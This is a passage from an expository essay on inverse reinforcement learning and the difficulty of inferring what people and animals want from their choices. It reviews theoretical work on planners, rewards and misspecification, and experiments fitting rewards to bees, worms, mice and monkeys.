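His choices determine only the product of his precision and the difference in value between tea and coffee. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee to him, his precision is 0.405, and he cares what he drinks but chooses poorly. The same choices would also fit a man who chooses well but barely cares, with a precision of 4.05 and a difference of only 0.1. If the difference were 1, that second man would pick tea on 98% of days.

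*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake. A researcher who assumes the wrong level of rationality will also misjudge the size of the rewards.

We can score Tom the way we scored the cat, with 0% for choosing by coin toss every day and 100% for always picking the better drink.

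| Explanation | Precision | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor chooser who cares | 0.405 | 1 | 20% |
| A sharp chooser who barely cares | 4.05 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Someone who prefers coffee but tends to pick the worse drink | −0.405 | −1 | −20% |
| Someone whose taste varies from day to day and who always follows it | Unlimited | Varies | 100% |

The poor chooser and the sharp chooser get the same score because, as with the cat, the unit of reward cancels out. We need to tell them apart only if we want to measure Tom's competence by precision itself.

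The other two explanations change the score completely. Most models rule out a negative precision from the start, which is already an assumption about competence. An economist following Rust would favour the last explanation, that Tom has a hidden reason for every choice.

The difference may instead come from Tom's circumstances. Suppose he likes both drinks equally, but the coffee machine is broken one day in five. He has to drink tea on those days and picks it on half of the others, which also adds up to 60%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a fitted reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the researcher has left out. If the researcher left out the broken machine, the fitted reward would wrongly indicate that Tom prefers tea.

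### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem in general. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the researcher knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person in a second environment, which helped so much with the cat, would add nothing.

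Even with such data, any reward can fit, because for any policy and any reward there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy. Suppose we know every move Priya would make at chess. Here are four ways to split her policy into a planner and a reward.

| Planner | Reward | How well Priya does |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly skilled, with human weaknesses | Winning | Well, but not perfectly |
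| The same planner in reverse | Losing | Very badly |
| Greedy, always taking the action that pays most right now | 1 for any move she would make, 0 for any other | Perfectly |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Perfectly, since nothing could have paid more |

The reversed split works because two minus signs cancel. If p is the planner and R is the reward, p(R) is the policy they produce. The reversed planner, −p, produces for any reward the policy that p produces for the negative of that reward. Given −R, it therefore produces p(−(−R)) = p(R), so Priya makes the same moves.

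We can also reverse the greedy split, so that Priya loses a point on every move she makes and would have lost nothing by making any other. She can therefore get a perfect score or the worst possible score for the same chess games, depending on the split.

It sounds silly to suggest that a good chess player is trying to lose, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which two exactly opposite rewards are both believable explanations of a player's choice. Alice is playing against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the player with the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and be going by the odds of the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his confidence that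 he has the tens.

If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. The code would settle the question as long as we knew what its variables stood for. For a human Alice, we would have to work out which brain activity stood for her chance of winning, and nobody can do that yet for a hand of poker.

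### The simplest split

Choosing the simplest split, as Occam's razor recommends, would not reliably rule out the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program. In any split that fits Priya, running the planner on the reward reproduces her policy, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. The greedy split needs only a program for her policy and a few extra lines to give a reward of 1 for every move that matches it, which makes it almost as simple as a split can be. The split whose planner ignores its reward is about as simple. Reversing a split takes very little code, so a split in which Priya wants to lose is also about as simple as the one in which she wants to win.

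Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the split we would find reasonable is more complicated than the contrived ones. Specifying it requires recording how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also requires settling questions on which people disagree, such as whether the common answers to Allais's gambles are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim about complexity but don't prove it.

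If the conjecture is wrong, and the shortest description of Priya's play is a reward plus a skilled planner, that split might be a few bits shorter than its rivals. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting for environments, a ten-bit advantage would make it about a thousand times more probable. But an advantage this small can depend on the programming language. Engineers often minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and in a language designed for them, the reversed split might be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, since someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the split we want. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations like adding a minus sign take little code, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

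Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time would penalise the greedy planner, which has to run Priya's whole policy once for every possible move to find the one that is rewarded. But a slightly longer planner can recognise this kind of reward and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated would exclude both the greedy planner and the planner that ignores its reward, but a planner that uses one in some situations and the other in the rest could still meet the requirement.

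So behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough, and a researcher also has to assume something about what people want or how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and point out that people must share some, because they often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the assumptions need to be. Assuming only that Priya does better than chance at getting what she wants rules out the reversed split, but not the greedy one.

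### How wrong can the assumption be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a researcher assumes the wrong model of choice. A researcher who wrongly assumes softmax will still find a reward with the right best policy if, in every situation, the subject takes the best action more often than any worse one and takes every action at least occasionally. This assumption is much weaker than softmax, but it is enough to conclude that Tom prefers tea, and therefore that he scores 20%.

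This partly avoids the circularity. We assume only that Tom picks the better drink more often than the worse one, so we can still learn from his score how much more often he does. The drawback is that no one can get a negative score on a simple choice, even though people sometimes fail more often than they succeed. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment chose the trial with more pain, and on this assumption we would have to conclude that they preferred it. Similarly, if Ada wanted a family but put off having one every year, we would have to conclude that she didn't want one.

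Other uses of a reward require more accurate assumptions about the subject. A researcher who wants to rank all policies correctly, not only identify the best one, can be wrong about the subject's precision but nothing else. Assuming that the subject always picks the best action leaves no room for error. All the standard models can fail if the researcher has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the subject's actions do.

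Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a mistake about the discount factor, however small, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. The distance between the true reward and the inferred one can reach 0.5.

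For example, the cat's discount factor is 0.9, but suppose we think it is 0.89. The formula for its reward lets us choose any V for each place, so we choose −1,000 for the bowl and 0 for the sofa. The resulting reward reproduces the cat's behaviour exactly if the discount factor is 0.89. With the true discount factor, the values we chose no longer cancel exactly, which leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends at the bowl. The best policy would then be to go to the sofa and stay there, although the real cat spends most of its time at the bowl.

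Nobody would choose a V of −1,000 for a cat. If we assume instead that the cat's reward depends only on where it is, the same mistake has little effect. We would calculate that the bowl is worth 1.56 more than the sofa, instead of the correct 1.54. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the remaining rewards must include the true one. They also point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

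They found that small errors in the observed behaviour cause a similar problem. A man who picks tea 50.1% of the time and a man who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but they behave almost identically. This is less worrying than it sounds, since neither man would lose much if we got his preference wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that small biases can cause enormous errors in the inferred reward if chosen to do so, but they also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, better psychology would steadily improve estimates of what people want. Skalse and Abate object that one condition, that a single reward fits the data best, is usually false, and that another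 is hard to interpret and may not hold in practice. Both sides could be right, because Hong, Bhatia and Dragan describe favourable cases while Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong. Nobody has shown which is closer to the situation of a researcher studying a real person.

### When biases help

What someone wants can be easier to infer if they have predictable weaknesses than if they always choose perfectly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver in traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges into the same gap whether or not she likes going fast, because merging is sensible either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so we learn more about her reward by watching her.

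Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated subjects in 20 randomly generated environments, with 64 possible rewards. They gave the subjects biases such as optimism, short-sightedness, an exaggerated sense of control, and a tendency to care only about the most intense moment of an experience. After watching 30 steps, an observer who knew a subject's bias could usually infer its reward more accurately than that of a perfectly rational subject. Every bias they tried had this effect at some strength, except a distorted view of gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, watching a driver that planned three steps ahead removed half of the uncertainty about which reward it had, while watching one that planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

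But the observer has to account for the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased subjects as ordinary softmax choosers, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough. This is encouraging because psychologists know much more about the types of bias than about their strengths.

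This reply replaces the assumption that people are competent with an assumption about how they are incompetent. That is an improvement if we can learn about people's biases without already knowing what they want. Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations partly because they couldn't do this. To check an inference about a real person, they would have needed that person's true reward, which they couldn't have found without making assumptions about the person's biases.

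### False beliefs and doughnuts

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, try to infer reward, beliefs and biases together. The main bias they model is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and then more slowly. Suppose a person divides each reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. To her, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so she takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

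In one of their examples, a woman goes out to eat three times. Twice she ends up at a doughnut shop. The third time, she takes a longer route that avoids it and eats at a vegetarian café. A model without this kind of discounting would infer that she prefers doughnuts and that the third trip was a random slip. Evans and colleagues' model put the probability that she really prefers the café at 59%, since the detour makes sense if she knows she gives in to doughnuts when she is near them.

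Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The researchers take this as support for the model, but with so few people the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The test also shows only whether the model agrees with human judgement, not whether either is right. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

The 59% also depends on how competent we expect the woman to be. When Evans and colleagues assumed at the outset that she was less likely to choose very randomly, the probability that she prefers the café rose. With so few trips, the conclusion about what she wants depends partly on the assumption about how well she chooses.

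False beliefs make more explanations possible. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, she may have set out for noodles thinking it was open, then settled for the café. Evans and colleagues' model keeps several such explanations and gives each a probability, which seems right.

In *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), Wu, Schrater and Pitkow also infer beliefs and rewards together. They simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes and overestimates how often food appears and disappears. From its behaviour, they recovered both its mistaken beliefs and how much it disliked walking and pressing buttons. They assumed the animal acts rationally given its beliefs, apart from a little randomness. That is reasonable for a simulated animal built to act that way, but with a real animal, their method would treat a lapse in planning as a false belief or an unusual reward.

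### Known stakes

We can also break the circle by measuring competence where we already know the reward. Suppose one Tom is a poor chooser who values tea £1 more than coffee, and another is a sharp chooser who values it 10p more. Without any payments, both pick tea 60% of the time. Now their employer pays them 10p each time they choose coffee. The sharp chooser becomes indifferent and picks tea half the time, while the poor chooser still picks it 59% of the time. By varying the payment, we can work out how many pence more each Tom values tea than coffee and how reliably he responds to a difference of a penny.

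This assumes that a penny is worth the same to both Toms. If the Tom who barely responds is rich, he may choose well but hardly care about 10p. We would then have to find out how much he cares about money, which is the original problem. The assumption is safer where people have chosen to compete for something. Rawat and Rust discuss tennis, where we can reasonably treat a server's reward as known and infer his beliefs from his choice of serves.

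The method also assumes that competence carries over from one kind of choice to another, but Tom may be half asleep at the drinks machine and very careful with his savings. There is a more serious problem even if the assumption holds. If we assume that Tom is as competent in the rest of his life as he was in the test with known stakes, we can use his other choices to infer what he wants. But we can't then use those choices as an independent measure of his intelligence, because we have already assumed how competently he makes them.

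### Asking people

We could simply ask Tom whether he prefers tea. Asking can help when behaviour misleads. A man who smokes every day may tell us he wishes he could stop, which we would not learn from watching him smoke.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, what someone says counts as more behaviour. A Tom who always pursues the opposite of his reward would also lie about it, so asking him what he wants can't show whether he is pursuing it or its opposite. This is a fair point about what can be proved, but we have no reason to think people are like this. People's ordinary mistakes about themselves are a more serious worry. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

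Asking therefore assumes that people are honest and know what they want. Knowing what one wants is still a kind of competence, but it is different from the ability to get it. Someone can know she wants to be a doctor and still be bad at passing exams. If we ask Ada at 20 what she wants from life and look at what she has achieved at 40, we don't have to infer her goals from her success, so we avoid the circularity. But she would still score lower if she had changed her mind at 30 for good reasons, and we can't use this method for a crow because we can't ask it what it wants.

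## How well do fitted rewards describe simple animals?

Pierre expected reward to explain simple animals better than people, and biologists had been trying something similar since the 1970s. Simple animals are also practical to study because an experimenter can build a worm's entire environment, control its hunger, and repeat the experiment with hundreds of other worms. But our example of the cat with the jammed door showed that a reward can fit behaviour perfectly in one place and make wrong predictions in another. The most important test in each study is therefore whether the fitted reward predicts the animal's behaviour in a new environment or bodily state. A reward that hasn't passed such a test may only summarise the data it was fitted to.

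### Natural selection's costs and the animal's goals

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, called his version of the method *inverse optimality*. Biologists usually guessed what an animal should maximise and then checked whether it did. McFarland instead started with the behaviour, assumed it maximised something, and tried to work out what. Ng and Russell published their algorithms for the same kind of problem more than 20 years later.

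McFarland distinguished the *cost function*, which natural selection imposes on an animal, from the *goal function*, which the animal acts on. The cost function measures how much each situation and activity reduces the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. The goal function measures how much weight the animal itself gives them, so it corresponds to the animal's own reward.

Suppose a hungry gull is sitting on its eggs. If it leaves to feed, crows may eat the eggs, but if it stays, it gets weaker. On an island with no crows, leaving the nest is much less dangerous, so the cost function is different. But a gull that moves there may still stay on its eggs, because it inherited its goal function from ancestors that lived with crows. Someone who watched this gull could learn how much it cares about guarding its eggs, but not how dangerous it is to leave them.

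In an animal perfectly adapted to its surroundings, the two functions would match. A biologist who knows the dangers of a habitat can therefore make a reasonable guess at what a well-adapted animal wants there. The guess is less reliable in a laboratory because the animal's ancestors evolved elsewhere.

### What a honeybee maximises

Biologists who study foraging call the quantity that an animal maximises its *currency*. The usual choice is the net energy gained (the energy in the food minus the energy spent getting it) per unit of time. Honeybees don't seem to use this currency. Worker bees carry nectar home in a pouch called the crop. In 1985, Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston reported that bees often flew home with the crop only partly full, although they could have collected more.

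Nectar is heavy, so a bee uses more energy to fly as its crop fills. In an example with invented numbers, the round trip from the hive takes 100 seconds and uses 10 units of energy. Each flower provides 10 units and takes 10 seconds, and the crop is full after 20 flowers. Carrying the nectar from n flowers uses an extra n²/10 units.

| Flowers visited | Energy collected | Energy spent | Seconds | Net gain per second | Net gain per unit spent |
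|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 150 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 20 | 200 | 50 | 300 | 0.50 | 3 |

A bee fills its crop before going home if it maximises its gain per second, but goes home after ten flowers if it maximises its gain per unit of energy spent.

Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues gave bees artificial flowers and varied the flight distance between flowers. The bees took smaller loads when the flights were longer, and energy gain per unit of energy used predicted load size much better than energy gain per second. This is a good result by our standard, because a single currency predicted behaviour in several environments. However, the study compared only two currencies on one kind of decision. Josué Núñez had suggested that bees go home early for another reason, to exchange information about food with the rest of the colony.

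The result also fits McFarland's cost function. Neukirch reported in 1982 that a worker's lifespan seems to depend on how much energy it uses in flight. If a worker could use 10,000 units of energy before it died, it would gain 40,000 units for the colony by always leaving after ten flowers, but only 30,000 by filling its crop. The bee's goal function could still be much simpler. A bee that went home whenever its load felt too heavy for the distance between flowers might collect the same amounts without tracking energy.

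Other animals seem to use different currencies. Kacelnik found in 1984 that starlings collecting food for their chicks came closer to maximising energy per unit of time. We therefore can't assume that a currency that works for one species works for another.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

Schmid-Hempel and his colleagues chose two candidate rewards in advance and compared them. Inverse reinforcement learning lets researchers search a much larger set. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues believed they were the first to apply this method to a freely behaving animal (*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, 2018).

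Yamaguchi and colleagues studied *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons. On a plate that is warmer at one end than the other, a worm heads for the 20 °C part if it has lived at that temperature with plenty of food, but avoids it if it has starved at that temperature. The researchers placed 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates that ran from 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C, or 20 to 26 °C, and tracked them for an hour. They described each worm's situation by two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing for the worm.

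A crawling worm can't turn instantly, so not all of its movement reflects what it wants. The model therefore starts with how a worm would move if it didn't steer, which is to carry on in roughly the same direction with some random variation. If p is the probability of reaching a new state s′ without steering, and v(s′) is the value of that state, the worm reaches it with probability

π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) · e^(v(s′)).

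Suppose an unsteered worm is equally likely to end up slightly warmer or slightly cooler, and the warmer state is worth 1 more. The worm will then steer so that it reaches the warmer state 73% of the time. Steering carries a penalty that grows as the worm's movements depart further from the unsteered ones, and here the penalty is 0.11. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) uses the same type of model for animals that move in groups.

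With this model, researchers can calculate the reward from the values without the ambiguity we found with the cat, but only because they assume that reward depends on the worm's state alone and that they know how an unsteered worm moves. If worms tend to veer in some way the researchers left out, the fitted reward will make veering look like something the worm wants.

For fed worms, the most attractive state was a steady 20 °C. They favoured rising temperatures when they were below 20 °C and falling temperatures when they were above it. They also tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms found 20 °C less attractive than the temperatures around it, and their preferences did not depend on whether the temperature was rising or falling. They still tended to follow lines of constant temperature.

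Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the model by dividing the recordings into nine parts, fitting the values to eight and predicting the ninth. For fed worms, a model that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted movements significantly better than one that used temperature alone. Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25 °C gathered around 20 °C, as the real ones did. The researchers also fitted the model to worms without the AFD neurons, a pair that responds to changes in temperature. These worms preferred the cold, and their fitted values no longer depended on how the temperature was changing. The model contained no information about neurons, so this is good evidence that it captured something real about how worms navigate.

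The fit is weaker evidence about what worms want. The held-out data came from the same recordings as the data used for fitting, and the researchers fitted fed and starved worms separately, so neither reward had to predict the other group's behaviour. They could have fitted the reward on two of the plates and tested it on the third. The model also failed to explain when worms make sharp turns, which the researchers attribute to having little data from those moments.

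The reward also seems to be a learned value, like that of the $10 note. The plates had no food on them, so 20 °C was probably attractive because the worms had found food at that temperature before, as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest. A worm raised at 17 °C would presumably need a different reward. They also claim to have identified which states are pleasant and unpleasant for the worm, but this goes further than their evidence because they measured only where the worms went.

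### A labyrinth in the dark

Mice are more complicated than worms, and what they want can change within an hour. In 2021, Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published recordings of mice exploring a labyrinth in darkness for seven hours. The labyrinth had 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers used two groups of ten mice and kept one group short of water.

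Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow used these recordings in 2022 to fit a reward that changes over time. They described it as a mixture of a few maps, each of which assigns a fixed reward to every place in the labyrinth. With two maps, the reward at time t is

r(place, t) = w₁(t) · map₁(place) + w₂(t) · map₂(place).

Suppose the first map gives 1 at the water port, the second gives 1 at the entrance to the home cage, and both give 0 everywhere else. A thirsty mouse might start with weights of 3 and 1, so it heads for the water. After it has drunk enough, the weights might be 0.5 and 1, so it goes home. Ashwood and her colleagues assumed that the weights change gradually.

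Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assumed instead that a mouse has several separate rewards and switches abruptly between them. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and finds which one best explains each move. It then refits each reward to the moves it seems to explain, and repeats both steps. Their method predicted the mice's moves better than Ashwood's did on the fifth of each group's recordings that they had held out for testing.

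For the thirsty mice, they found one reward that led to the water port and another that led back to the entrance. The first dominated early in a visit and the second later. For the mice with free access to water, they found one reward for wandering around the labyrinth and another for returning to the entrance. They conclude that goals probably change abruptly rather than gradually. But on a simulated grid, their method also did better than Ashwood's when both used only one reward, so part of its advantage comes from fitting each reward better and not from the abrupt switches.

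The rewards are plausible, but they depend on how the researchers described the mouse's situation. A thirsty mouse that has just drunk has no reason to stay at the port, because the port won't give more water for 90 seconds. A model that includes only the mouse's location needs a second reward to explain why the mouse leaves. With the time since the last drink added, a single reward for water might explain some of the same moves. Similarly, the man who wanted a different dish for dinner looked inconsistent only because the model omitted what he had eaten for lunch.

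The two groups of mice would be ideal for testing whether rewards fitted in one bodily state predict behavior in another. If thirst changes only how much a mouse cares about water, the reward for going home should be the same in both groups. Researchers could fit that reward to the thirsty mice and use it to predict when the others go home. Zhu and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, so they didn't test this.

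### How many rewards does a mouse have?

A mouse may give up on a goal because of many small disappointments, not only the latest one. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) therefore used a small neural network with a memory of the mouse's earlier moves to determine which reward applies at each step. They tested it on 238 stretches of 500 moves by the thirsty mice. On held-out moves, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual move averaged −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method by Jingyang Ke and colleagues, in which rewards also depend on the past. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 52% and 48%. Choosing at random among four possible moves would give 25%.

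The prediction kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added rewards.

| Number of rewards | Average log-probability | Equivalent probability of the mouse's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues settled on three rewards, for seeking water, going home and exploring. They reasoned that the labyrinth has only two obvious goals and that improvements were smaller from four rewards onwards. Zhu and colleagues had chosen two rewards for thirsty mice in the same labyrinth, using a measure that penalises extra parameters. Sheng and colleagues also warn that with too many rewards, the model divides behaviour into pieces that nobody can name. That is a sensible reason to limit the number of rewards if the aim is a readable description, but a mouse could want something we have no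 name for.

The held-out scores may also be too high. The network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step. If Sheng and colleagues calculated the scores with this input, the network was given the move it was supposed to predict, and extra rewards gave it more ways to use that information.

The researchers also chose the names. Zhu and colleagues call a mouse "tired" when it heads for the entrance and stays there, while Sheng and colleagues call the corresponding goal "home". A mouse that wants to rest and one that wants to be at home would behave the same way here, unless the experimenter gave them somewhere else to rest.

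Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. With four rewards, it divided the recordings into periods of moving towards or away from an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments. But someone who moves a cup presumably has one goal, and grasping and carrying are steps towards it. The method can find the stages of a task without showing that the person wants each one for its own sake, and the same may be true of the mice.

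### When mistakes become goals

If researchers allow an animal's reward to change, they can explain its mistakes as changes in what it wants. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine thirsty mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had learned which spout gave water, the water moved to the other one. The best strategy was to return to the same spout after getting water and switch after getting nothing.

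The fitted model had three rewards, each with its own pattern of choices. In the pattern the researchers call "exploitation", mice mostly followed the best strategy and were correct 86% of the time. In the "disengaged" pattern, they stayed with the same spout after a success but chose at random after a failure, and were correct 64% of the time. In the "exploration" pattern, they tended to switch to the other spout even if they had just got water, and were correct 56% of the time. Overall, they were correct 74% of the time.

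The second and third patterns contain many mistakes if we score the mice by water, but if we use the reward that the model assigns to each trial, a mouse that leaves a working spout to explore is doing exactly what it wants. Zhu and colleagues give some evidence that the mice may have wanted to explore. Mice explored mostly just after the water had moved, and more so if they had been performing well before. But a mouse might also explore because it thinks the other spout could have water, in which case it wanted water all along. This is the problem of planners and rewards again, since the choices alone don't show whether the mouse changed its goal or its judgement about where the water was.

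*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the internal rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth with cues. A mouse that learns what a cue means will begin to approach it, and a model with a changing reward can describe this as a new desire. But the mouse may equally well have wanted the same thing from the first day and become better at getting it. A measure of intelligence would need to detect that improvement.

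Jha and colleagues also studied mice catching crickets, and found a small set of objectives that the mice switched between during a hunt. In both experiments, their models predicted held-out actions and generated longer stretches of behaviour that resembled the real animals'. Generating a whole hunt is a harder test than predicting the next move, because small errors can build up. But if the simulated mouse hunts in the same arena, this does not test whether the reward works elsewhere.

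### What the animal believes

An animal may also do badly because it is wrong about the world. Inverse rational control fits an animal's beliefs and rewards together. Wu and colleagues tried it on a simulated animal with two food boxes. The animal's rewards were 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing a button to open a box, −0.2 for each step of the journey between boxes, and 0.2 for resting between them. The colour of each box gave an unreliable hint about whether it held food. The animal thought food would appear in an empty first box with a probability of 0.2 per step, when the real figure was 0.15.

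If an animal presses buttons because it expects more food than it will get, a researcher who assumes it knows how much food to expect might wrongly conclude that it doesn't mind pressing them. Inverse rational control separates these two explanations by assuming that the animal understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about the numbers. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the method to tasks with continuous movement, again assuming that the animal acts rationally on its beliefs.

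Experiments with monkeys suggest that this assumption matters. Animals choosing between two sources of food often divide their choices in proportion to how much each source has provided, a pattern called matching. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports that very different strategies can produce matching. A monkey could predict when food will be ready from how long it has waited, or it could simply move to the other source after too many attempts without food. The researchers think their monkeys made predictions, partly because activity in the prefrontal cortex contained the information needed for this. A researcher who fitted a reward to matching alone would have to assume one of these strategies, and could get the wrong reward if the monkey used the other.

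*Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, a study of three macaques, concludes that foraging depends on timing, uncertainty and the effort of each action as well as on the rate of reward. If a model leaves out the effort of walking to a distant box, a monkey that avoids the walk may appear to dislike the food there.

### Looking for the right answer elsewhere

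Nobody knows a mouse's true reward, so researchers can't check a fitted reward directly, but they can test the fitting method on people first. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, both species performed the same on-screen balancing task, which they could do by pursuing either of two objectives. The researchers told human subjects which objective to use and confirmed that they could identify it from the subjects' behaviour. They then used the same behavioural signs to infer the monkeys' objectives. Testing the method this way is a much better check than showing that a reward fits the data well, although a monkey might use an objective that the researchers never gave to a human.

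Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, describe an animal's reward as a weighted sum of *motifs*, which are patterns of movement that it can reuse for different purposes. In a simulated grid with nine different goals, the rewards they recovered had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. The true rewards of the labyrinth mice weren't known, so they used an earlier algorithm to sort the recordings into seeking water, going home and exploring, then inferred a reward map for each and treated these maps as the truth. The rewards they recovered from motifs matched the most prominent parts of the maps. This isn't strong evidence about what the mice wanted, because the maps were also inferred from the mice's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also drew ideal maps, in which a mouse seeking water is rewarded only at the water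 port and a mouse going home only at the cage. The inferred maps and the maps recovered from motifs both had a correlation of only about 0.4 with these ideal maps.

Wang and colleagues' best test of new situations used monkeys that copied figures on a touchscreen. After fitting the model to simple shapes and practised figures, they found that 87% of the strokes in new figures closely matched strokes the monkeys already used. A method that relied on human labels for the strokes matched 90%. These results show that a monkey's movements carry over to new drawings, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a reward also carries over.

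Brain recordings are another possible check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues' recordings of mice moving freely around an arena without food or water. Markowitz's team had also measured dopamine in the striatum, a deep brain region important for choosing actions, and shown that a simulated agent could reproduce the mice's behaviour using the dopamine signal as its reward.

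Wu and colleagues did the reverse, inferring a reward from mouse behaviour to see whether it resembled dopamine. They divided the behaviour into ten types of movement, such as grooming and sniffing, and treated the mouse's choice of the next movement as its action. Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition, say from sniffing to grooming, so they inferred a range of possible rewards for each transition instead of one number. In 159 sequences, the average fitted reward correlated at around 0.3 with the average dopamine signal, which was better than they got by fitting a single number. The spread of the fitted rewards was also closer to the spread of the dopamine signals than it was with an older method.

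This is a more independent test than predicting more of the same behaviour. But a correlation of 0.3 means the fitted reward accounts for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine. The best version also used a lopsided range of rewards, which the researchers chose because they already knew dopamine signals are lopsided. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show what the mouse wants. If dopamine makes a mouse repeat whatever it has just done, common transitions will tend to have both a high fitted reward and a high dopamine signal, whether or not the mouse likes them. Wu and colleagues claim only to have found a range of rewards compatible with the behaviour and their assumptions.

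### What makes simple animals easier

Short lives help because a researcher can control an animal's whole history. Yamaguchi and colleagues knew the temperature at which their worms had lived and whether they had had food. *C. elegans* can also fertilise itself, so a laboratory can produce thousands of almost identical worms. Rolland and colleagues' method for identifying a reward requires subjects that want the same thing in different environments, and these worms are much more likely to meet that requirement than two people are. An animal with only a few weeks to live also can't be acting for rewards a year away, which limits the error from guessing its discount factor wrongly.

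In a controlled arena, researchers know where each action leads and can change the outcome. In the labyrinth, for example, they know that a left turn at a given junction always leads to the same place, and they could block a corridor to see what the mouse does instead. Someone watching a wild fox cross a field, by contrast, has to guess what it can smell and what it expects to find on the other side.

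Hunger and thirst are especially useful because an experimenter can change them without changing anything else. A homeostatic theory of reward predicts that water should become less rewarding as a mouse drinks. Researchers could include thirst in the model, fit the reward to the behavior of very thirsty and fully sated mice, and then predict what slightly thirsty mice will do. A correct prediction would be much better evidence for the reward than another good fit.

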